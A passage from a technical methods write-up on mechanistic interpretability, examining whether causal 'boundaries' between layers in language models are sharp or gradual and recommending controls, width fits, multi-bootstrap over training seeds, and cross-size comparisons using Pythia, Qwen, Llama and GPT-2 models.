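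However, the two interventions change different tokens and add different information. As with Variengien and Winsor's retrieval prompts, the change could simply show where information reaches the last token, here about two-thirds of the way through the layers. That would be more direct evidence about the route the information takes than about two stages of processing.

### What the crossing can show

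Both curves have fixed ends, like those in the earlier keyword and last-token swaps. Steering the month must work at the embedding and do nothing after the last layer. Steering the last token must do nothing at the embedding, because every prompt ends in "is", and must work after the last layer. The curves therefore have to cross in any model that can do the task, so the evidence for a sharp change has to come from how few layers the crossing takes.

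Haim and McNamee mark the intermediate layer where the effects of steering the answer and steering the interval are closest. Under a second rule, based on where a lightly smoothed difference crosses zero, the marked layer's depth agrees across tasks to within 2.5% of the model's depth, or less than one layer. This is good evidence that the location is repeatable, although all three tasks are clock-like arithmetic with similar wording. They give no confidence interval for the layer and no width for the change. The shading on their curves shows the spread of effects, as one standard deviation either side.

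The crossing point also depends on the strength of each intervention. Suppose that, from the first layer to the last, the question effect falls evenly from 10 logits to 0 and the answer effect rises evenly from 0 to 5. The curves cross two-thirds of the way through the network, although neither changes abruptly. If a longer steering vector doubled the answer effect, the crossing would move to the middle of the network.

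A better analysis would divide each curve by its own maximum and fit a location and width to each. A sharp handover would produce two narrow transitions at nearly the same layer. If the question effect faded over ten layers while the answer effect rose over another ten, the two curves could still cross within one layer, because even gently sloping lines cross at a single point.

### A sharp causal change with gradual geometry

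Haim and McNamee describe the causal transition as sharp and the accompanying change in the geometry of the states as more gradual. To study the geometry, they took the states of many tokens near the ends of sentences in Wikipedia text. At each layer, they measured the angle between every pair of states and checked whether pairs with a smaller angle also led to more similar next-token predictions. The correlation between angle and prediction became clearly positive in the late phase for differing tokens, and increased gradually across depth for the full stops that ended each sentence.

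Both descriptions could be correct, because the source of the answer could change abruptly while its format changes slowly. For example, two attention layers might copy all the information needed for the answer from the month token to the last token. Steering the month token after those layers would have no effect, so its curve would drop within two layers. The last token's state might then turn a few degrees at each later layer until it points in the direction that the unembedding matrix maps to "May".

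The measurements can't yet confirm this picture because they cover different tokens in different text. Running the geometric analysis on the last token of the months prompts would show whether the gradual change follows the handover or begins well before it. Calling one change sharp and the other gradual also requires measuring the width of the transition in each curve.

Haim and McNamee replaced a state's direction while preserving its length. At the last token, this changed the answer in the late layers, while altering only the length did almost nothing. At the month and interval tokens, replacing the direction had little effect at any depth. That is surprising for the earliest layers. These models normalise a state's length before attention, so giving January's embedding the direction of February's should give the first attention layer the input it would get from February. Results at the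 first and last layers that are known in advance aren't evidence for a boundary, but they are very useful for testing the code. Anyone using this intervention should therefore check that it reproduces the other prompt when applied at the embedding.

### Swapping whole states

A third approach is to patch complete states. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026), a self-published preprint, did this layer by layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reports a "commitment" threshold at 62–71% of depth. Patching before that depth barely changed the models' behaviour, while patching from there on flipped the answer at once, with a large shift in the margin. The preprint's earlier title, *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, summarises its view that states change gradually but their control over the answer changes abruptly.

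The abstract mentions three controls. Swapping a state with itself should change nothing, so this control checks the code. A random-norm control, presumably a random vector of matched length, tests whether any disturbance of that size would flip the answer. Shuffling positions tests whether each state has to go to the right token. None of these controls reproduced the main intervention's effect, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But like the controls on untrained networks, they don't show whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

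The abstract doesn't specify which token positions the swaps covered, and the interpretation depends on this. If the swaps had fully replaced the states at every position, the model would have continued exactly as on the other prompt, and the answer would have flipped even at the first layer. Swaps in early layers had no effect, so they must have left out some positions or replaced the states only in part. If they covered only the last token, and both prompts ended in the same word, the effect was guaranteed to rise from nothing to a complete flip.

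Patching results depend on the token position. *Relation Before Entity* studied factual recall in four models, using prompts that might ask for the capital (the relation) of France (the entity). At the last token, information about the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity did. Patching the entity's own token already succeeded at least 90% of the time in early layers. A single commitment layer can't describe all three results. The relation came before the entity at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 in all four models, so this order is more robust than the exact layer at which either began to control the output.

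Flips can also overstate how sharp the change is. A continuous alternative is the share of the margin that a swap transfers,

$$T_l = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

where the recipient is the prompt being processed and the donor supplies the state. $T_l$ is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it transfers the donor's margin completely. Suppose the recipient's margin is +2 and the donor's is −8. The answer flips when $T_l$ reaches 0.2. If the researcher exchanges their roles, it flips when $T_l$ reaches 0.8. On a gradual curve these flips would be many layers apart, so running every swap in both directions can reveal a slow change even in data that record only the top answer.

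The preprint's large margin shift suggests more than a narrow crossing of a threshold, but the transition could still be several layers wide. The fitted width of $T_l$ on individual prompts would settle whether it is. Resolution is also limited, since one layer of GPT-2 Small is 8% of its depth.

### How later layers can build an abrupt response

Even a sharp curve in a continuous measure doesn't prove that the states changed sharply. Researchers sometimes mix two prompts' states at one layer in varying proportions instead of swapping them. In some cases the output hardly changes over most of the range and then switches quickly. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. Adding a chosen direction to a state at gradually increasing strength can produce a similar switch.

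These experiments find sharpness in the strength of the perturbation, which is different from sharpness in depth. The perturbation enters at one layer, but every later layer can amplify it a little. A toy network shows how the two kinds of sharpness can be confused. Each state is a position on a line from −1, for answer A, to +1, for answer B. Each of 32 layers multiplies the position it receives by 1.2, without going past −1 or +1. In this example, the state a researcher swaps in moves evenly from −1 to +1 as the swap moves from the first layer to the last.

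| Swap after layer | Position of the swapped state | Position at the output |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.13 | −1 |
| 15 | −0.06 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 18 | 0.13 | 1 |

Between layers 15 and 17, the output undergoes 98% of its total change, while the swapped state undergoes only 6% of its total change. All 32 layers perform the same operation, so the network has no boundary. The causal curve is narrow because the 16 layers after the midpoint together multiply small differences by about 18.

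Mixing states at the suspected layer can show whether later layers sharpen a gradual change. The researcher replaces the states at all positions with a blend of the two prompts' states and varies the donor's share from 0 to 100%. If the margin changes steadily with the share, later layers do little sharpening, and a narrow depth curve is better evidence of an abrupt change in the states. In the toy network, by contrast, nearly all of the change in margin at layer 16 would occur between donor shares of 47% and 53%.

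In real networks, later layers don't always exaggerate a difference, so this needs to be measured for each task. Ahmad and colleagues found roughly proportional responses over the whole range from normal activation to full swap, although they moved only one or two neurons at a time.

### What to report

The following results would let a reader separate an abrupt change in the states from compensation, uneven doses and sharpening by later layers.

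- **The transferred share of the margin at each layer, with its fitted width.** Flip rates can accompany this but not replace it. The report should name the positions changed and give results for swaps in both directions.
- **At least two types of ablation, such as averages and states from other prompts.** McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts because the effect varied considerably from one to another. If zero ablation is included, it should also be run with normalisation held fixed. A boundary whose location moves by several layers between ablations belongs partly to the method.
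- **Partial strengths as well as complete replacement.** Four or five strengths at the layers around the proposed boundary would show whether the response is steady or abrupt.
- **Random directions of matched length, and a real direction that shouldn't change the answer.** In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to anything the model uses, so beating it is easy. In the months task, "two months from March" and "one month from April" both lead to May. Steering the last token by the difference between them is a stricter control, because it adds real information about the question without changing the answer.
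- **A control matched for damage.** Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in depth, behavioural damage and disturbance to the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backup heads, which tied the result to the particular heads removed. A boundary study could similarly choose interventions elsewhere in the network that disturb the output equally.
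- **Individual prompt curves.** Rushing and Nanda found that compensation for the same head ranged from almost none to more than the original contribution, depending on the token. An average deletion curve can therefore be flat even when removing the layer harms some predictions and improves others.

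## Repeating the test across prompts, training seeds and model sizes

A boundary that passes every test on one model and one set of prompts might still be specific to them. Repeating the analysis on other kinds of prompt shows whether the boundary appears only for one task or is a general property of the model. Models that differ only in their training seed can show whether the same training recipe reliably produces the boundary. Deeper models are needed to test the last part of the definition of sharpness, that the boundary's width doesn't grow with the model's depth.

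### Reporting a location for each type of prompt

An early experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, found very different locations for different prompts. It used causal tracing, a form of patching. The researcher added noise to one token's embedding, which spoiled the prediction, then restored the clean state of one token at one layer and measured how much of the prediction came back. Restoring the noised token helped in early layers, and restoring the last token helped in late ones. The layers where one took over from the other show roughly when the information moved. Overall, this happened around layers 10 to 15 for memorised text and around layer 30 for factual recall. Averages for three types of prompt gave these ranges:

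| Prompt type | Example | Centre of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised strings | ".co." followed by "uk" | Layers 7–13 |
| Memorised English phrases | "From Wikipedia, the free" followed by "encyclopedia" | Layers 15–22 |
| Factual recall | "The capital city of Wales is called" followed by "Cardiff" | Layers 25–35 |

The information had to move at some depth because both ends of these curves are fixed, but the test did not force that depth to differ between factual prompts and the others. The evidence comes from only about 40 prompts, and the factual ones also tended to be longer and harder for the model. Even so, the difference in depth is too large to ignore in a claim about the whole model.

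Pooling such prompts would give a misleading boundary. If equal numbers of the three types each change in a single step, at layers 10, 18 and 30 respectively, the pooled curve crosses its halfway point at layer 18, where only a third of the prompts change. The curve's 10–90% width is 20 layers. Adding more factual prompts would move this halfway point without any change in the model.

Difficulty may matter less than the type of task. Csordás and colleagues calculated an average depth for each problem,

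$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on the processing of later tokens. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. They used 20 examples at each level. An average depth can stay the same while the effects spread out, so the result concerns location and not width.

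Comparisons between prompt types also need a baseline for each type. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer short logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown". They swapped the state of one word in a rule and recorded how often the model gave the answer that the new word called for. For "if" rules in GPT-2 Small, this rate fell from about 50% to 5% by layer 6. For "all" rules, it stayed at 40% or more in every model and was constant across depth in the DeepSeek and Gemma models. They take the constant rate to mean that these models revisit the rule at every layer.

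A swap after the last layer can't affect the answer, so a 40% rate at that depth must come from answers that would have matched without the swap. If the rate is also 40% at every earlier layer, the swap may have had no effect.

A claim about the whole model needs evidence from many tasks, however many prompts each task has. The earlier calculation for prompts also works for tasks. If the tasks are exchangeable, the range of boundary locations across $n$ tasks includes the location for a new task with probability at least $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is 90% for 19 tasks but only 50% for three. Haim and McNamee tested three clock-arithmetic tasks, so even the 50% applies only to other tasks of that kind.

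### Training seeds and other seeds

A training seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, while a sampling seed only determines the prompts, noise or other random choices in an analysis. Papers often report results over "three seeds" without specifying which kind. For example, *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) uses three random seeds for each GPT-2 size, but it describes rerunning the analysis on the public models, not training new ones.

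Fine-tuning should also be repeated with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and reports that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote as the error bar. These runs all start from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between pretraining runs.

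Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model ten times, but for small models they can use three public collections instead: *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025).

| Collection | Training runs | Layers | Main limitation for boundary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 runs of BERT-Base | 12 | BERT reads text in both directions |
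| PolyPythias | 10 at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters | 6, 12 or 24 | No larger models |
| DataDecide | 3 for each combination of 25 datasets and 14 sizes, up to 1B | 8, 12 or 16 | Below 1B, the second and third runs stop early |

Van der Wal and colleagues also describe ten GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues, at 124 and 355 million parameters, and ten non-public runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

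Two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher using these runs should decide before looking at the boundary whether to exclude the unstable ones, and should report the results with and without them. Dropping a run because its boundary is in the wrong place would make the boundary's location look more consistent across seeds than it is.

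### Stability on one measure doesn't carry over to another

Changing the training seed affects some measures much more than others. In one task with BERT, Sellam and colleagues found that accuracy was about 62.6% in every run, give or take 1.2 points, while a measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. So even if the loss or one benchmark score is stable across seeds, the boundary may not be.

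Varying only the initial weights or only the data order may still reveal most of the variation between training seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss across five 300-million-parameter models was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. The same may not hold for a boundary's location.

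Representations can look alike across seeds even if the boundary falls at different layers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probes recovered similar amounts of linguistic information in different runs. But each probe used a weighted sum of all the layers, so the information could have been in different layers in different runs without changing the score. Comparing the probes' learned layer weights would test location more directly.

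*Logic Before Language* (2026) comes closer, because it compares whole CKA maps. For a model with ordinary pretraining, the maps from three seeds had an average correlation of 0.9955. Such a high correlation would be strong evidence of a fixed boundary if the maps had two perfectly distinct blocks. In a hypothetical 24-layer map of that kind, moving the boundary by one layer would lower the correlation to 0.84. But maps with no blocks, where similarity fades steadily with distance between layers, could correlate just as highly.

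Seed variation may also depend on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differed between runs during training. The predictions diverged early, then grew closer again in the larger models but not in the smallest ones. How much a boundary varies across seeds in small models may therefore be a poor guide to how much it varies in large ones.

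### Why thousands of prompts can't replace a second training run

Suppose a boundary's location varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 layers, and individual prompts vary around their run's location with a standard deviation of 3 layers. With $S$ runs and $P$ new prompts for each run, the standard error of the average location is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{S} + \frac{3^2}{SP}}$$

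| Training runs | Prompts per run | Total prompts | Standard error in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.48 |

With a single training run, using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the error. Ten runs with ten prompts each give a much smaller error than one run with 10,000. A researcher who bootstraps over the 10,000 prompts from a single run will get a standard error of 0.03 layers, which is fifty times too small for a claim about the training recipe.

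For a claim about one named model, though, 0.03 would be right. Sellam and colleagues make this distinction between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. You need a second training run to claim that training a model like Llama 3.1 8B produces a boundary at layer 15, but not to claim that Llama 3.1 8B itself has one there.

### Resampling training runs and prompts together

The bootstrap over prompts captures only one source of uncertainty. The multi-bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced with their models, resamples training runs as well. For a boundary, the procedure could be:

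1. Measure the same prompts in every training run.
2. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement.
3. Separately draw groups of prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every selected run.
4. Fit a location and a width to each selected run, then average the fitted values.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times, and report the middle 95% of the averages.

Step 4 fits the runs separately because averaging over runs, like averaging over prompts, can blur steps at different layers into a ramp.

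Resampling only one source of variation can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 runs for each and a test with 60 occupations. The second method gave lower bias, 0.192 compared with 0.256. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. When they resampled both, it was 0.132, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

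Their proof covers measures that are averages over test examples, such as accuracy, and they expect the method to work for other measures that behave like averages in large samples. The location of a fitted step may not behave this way, because it jumps from one whole layer to another, so intervals for it are less certain than intervals for the height of a curve.

Three training runs are also too few for a reliable interval. One resample in nine would contain the same run three times, and no resample could include a location that none of the three runs had. Listing all three locations is more informative. By the same calculation as for tasks, a new run's location would fall within the range of three earlier runs at least 50% of the time, rising to at least 82% for ten runs and 92% for 25.

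### Where the boundary should be in a deeper model

Before testing a second model size, the researcher should state how they expect the boundary's location to change. If a 12-layer model has a boundary at layer 6, there are at least three reasonable predictions for a 24-layer model. The boundary could stay at layer 6, at the same relative depth (layer 12), or at the same distance from the output (layer 18). A researcher who chose among these after seeing the result could count almost any location as a success.

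A real effect can peak at different relative depths in different models. Chauhan and colleagues swapped the state of the full stop after a prompt's first sentence, and the effect on the answer peaked at layer 4 in both GPT-2 Small and the DeepSeek model. Layer 4 is a third of the way through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, but a sixth of the way through the DeepSeek model, which has 24. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect at any depth.

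### Testing whether the width grows

If the fitted widths are 3, 6 and 12 layers in models with 12, 24 and 48 layers, the change is a ramp that stretches with the model. If they are 2, 2 and 2, the boundary is sharp. Intermediate results are possible too, so it helps to estimate the exponent

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(w_2/w_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the widths in models with $L_1$ and $L_2$ layers. It is 1 for a ramp that stretches in proportion to depth and 0 for a width that stays the same. Widths of 2, 3 and 4.5 layers would give 0.58, which is too high for a sharp boundary even though the first value looks sharp.

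Shallow models can't show whether a boundary is sharp or gradual. A gradual transition over 15% of the depth spans only 1.8 layers in a 12-layer model but 7.2 layers in a 48-layer one, so the deepest models available provide the strongest test.

In most model families, deeper models also have longer vectors and more parameters, so a change in the boundary's width could come from any of the three. The Pythia models help separate these causes because their depth and size don't always increase together. The table compares a two-layer boundary with a ramp that takes up a quarter of the depth.

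| Comparison | Layers | Width if sharp | Width if stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1.4B | 24 and 24 | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 and 32 | 2 and 2 | 8 and 8 |
| 410M and 1B | 24 and 16 | 2 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
| 1B and 1.4B | 16 and 24 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 6 |

The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers, so depth can't explain a difference in boundary width between them. Comparing the 410M and 1B models is a particularly good test because the 1B model is larger but has fewer layers, so its boundary should be narrower if the width depends on depth. The 1B and 1.4B models have vectors of the same length, so comparing them comes close to changing depth alone.

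Each Pythia model above 410M has only one public run, so a small difference between sizes could be due to the seed. The ten runs at 410M show roughly how much the boundary's width varies between seeds. If it ranges from 5 to 7 layers, a width of 7 in the 1.4B model is no evidence that size affects width. The 160M model has 12 layers, half as many as the 410M model, so comparing the ten runs at each size shows whether the width doubles with depth, while accounting for variation between seeds.

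The DataDecide models allow two further comparisons. The 16M model has 8 layers and the 20M model has 16, so they differ much more in depth than in size. The 20M and 1B models both have 16 layers, but the 1B model is about 60 times the size. Magnusson and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so the second comparison also changes the amount of training.

### Evidence that deeper models stretch the same processing

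Csordás and colleagues tested whether a deeper model performs new kinds of processing or spreads the same processing over more layers. They took two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which have 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one and measured the relative error,

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert}$$

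The error was lowest for layers at about the same relative depth, which formed a diagonal on the plot. They conclude that the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one. If so, a change that takes 3 layers in the small model should take about 5 in the large one, and a claim that it takes 3 in both would be doubtful.

The diagonal doesn't rule out a sharp boundary, though, because layers at the same relative depth would still tend to match if both models switched abruptly halfway through. Uniform stretching should make the low-error region a smooth diagonal band, while a sharp boundary should make it two square blocks that meet at a corner. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. Training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

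Csordás and colleagues found that layer contributions drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. The drop also appears near the middle of the 8B and 405B models, which have 32 and 126 layers, so its relative depth is roughly stable. Its width could also be compared across the models. If the drop spans 4 layers in the 8B model and widens in proportion to the number of layers, it would span 10 in the 70B model and about 16 in the 405B model. The researchers call the drop sharp but don't fit a width.

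Qwen 3 32B doesn't fit the pattern. Its early layers contribute less than its late ones, and it starts combining information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64. A single layer appears to do most of this combining. Yet the shift from partly erasing the residual stream to reinforcing it appeared in all the models tested, so whether the boundary generalises depends on which measure defines it.

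*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about stretching by measuring the angle by which each layer turns a token's residual-stream vector. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by small, similar angles. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, and the large turns at the two ends stayed about the same.

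If doubling the number of layers halves the angle by which each middle layer turns the vector, a change that requires a fixed total turn will take twice as many layers. This favours a gradual change in the middle of the network over a sharp boundary. The first and last layers behave more like sharp boundaries, since their large turns still take one layer each in deeper models. But the angle gives equal weight to all directions, so it could miss an abrupt change in a few directions that matter greatly for one task.

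Liu and colleagues think the steps probably shrink because most middle layers do similar work and reduce errors by averaging, much as repeated measurements do. The direction of one layer's update was only weakly related to that of the next, which is evidence against a single smooth path. If they are right, there may be no second kind of processing that begins at a mid-network boundary. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this account doesn't explain why the layers would come to behave alike.

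### A good linear fit can contain a sharp boundary

Nettasinghe and Joseph's title might suggest that processing becomes smoother as models grow. They studied how a small push to the last token's state at one layer affects the final output. For a prompt $p$, they approximate the effect of each layer on a small change $\delta x_l$ as

$$\delta x_{l+1} \approx A_l(p)\,\delta x_l$$

They then reduce each matrix to 32 dimensions and multiply the results to predict how far a push at any layer will move the output. Across ten classification tasks, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.77 in GPT-2 Small, 0.81 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large.

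The approximation uses a different matrix $A_l(p)$ for each layer $l$ and prompt $p$. It is linear in the sense that doubling a small push doubles its effect, but neighbouring layers can still do very different things. For example, if layer 16 rotated the state by 90 degrees and every other layer left it unchanged, the linear approximation would be perfect and the boundary would be one layer wide.

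A researcher could test for smoothness by fitting one shared matrix to a run of layers and then allowing it to change once. If a change at layer 16 improved predictions on new prompts far more than a change at any other layer, that would be evidence of a break. The comparison should include a matrix that changes gradually, as it should when fitting a step to an ordinary curve. Nettasinghe and Joseph choose new directions for the 32 dimensions at each layer, so the test would also need to use the same set of directions for every layer.

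The improvement with size is uncertain because it was measured on three models, with one training run each, that differ in depth and vector length as well as parameter count. Most of the improvement occurs between the two largest models, and not every task improves steadily with size.

### A pattern that changes between model families

Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the state after one layer with the state after a different layer, at every token, to test whether the model could use one in place of the other. For a single prompt, this is the same as skipping or repeating layers. If the model continues after layer 10 with the state from layer 7, it skips layers 8, 9 and 10. If it continues with the state from layer 13, it runs layers 11, 12 and 13 twice.

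In GPT-2 Small and Gemma, the middle layers were the hardest to replace, but in DeepSeek, layers became more interchangeable with depth. A researcher who had tested only the first two models, which come from different families, might have proposed a general rule that DeepSeek breaks. The role of punctuation also varied. The full stops and question mark were necessary and sufficient for good accuracy at five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

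These results are evidence against a universal pattern, but they don't show what causes the differences. The models differ in size (124 million, 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters), architecture and training. Chauhan and colleagues also updated all of GPT-2's weights during fine-tuning, but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for Gemma and DeepSeek. Gemma and DeepSeek still differed from each other, so the fine-tuning method can't be the whole explanation. Running the same experiment on Pythia 410M and 1.4B, and on several of the ten 410M runs, would show how much size and training seed can change the pattern within one model family.
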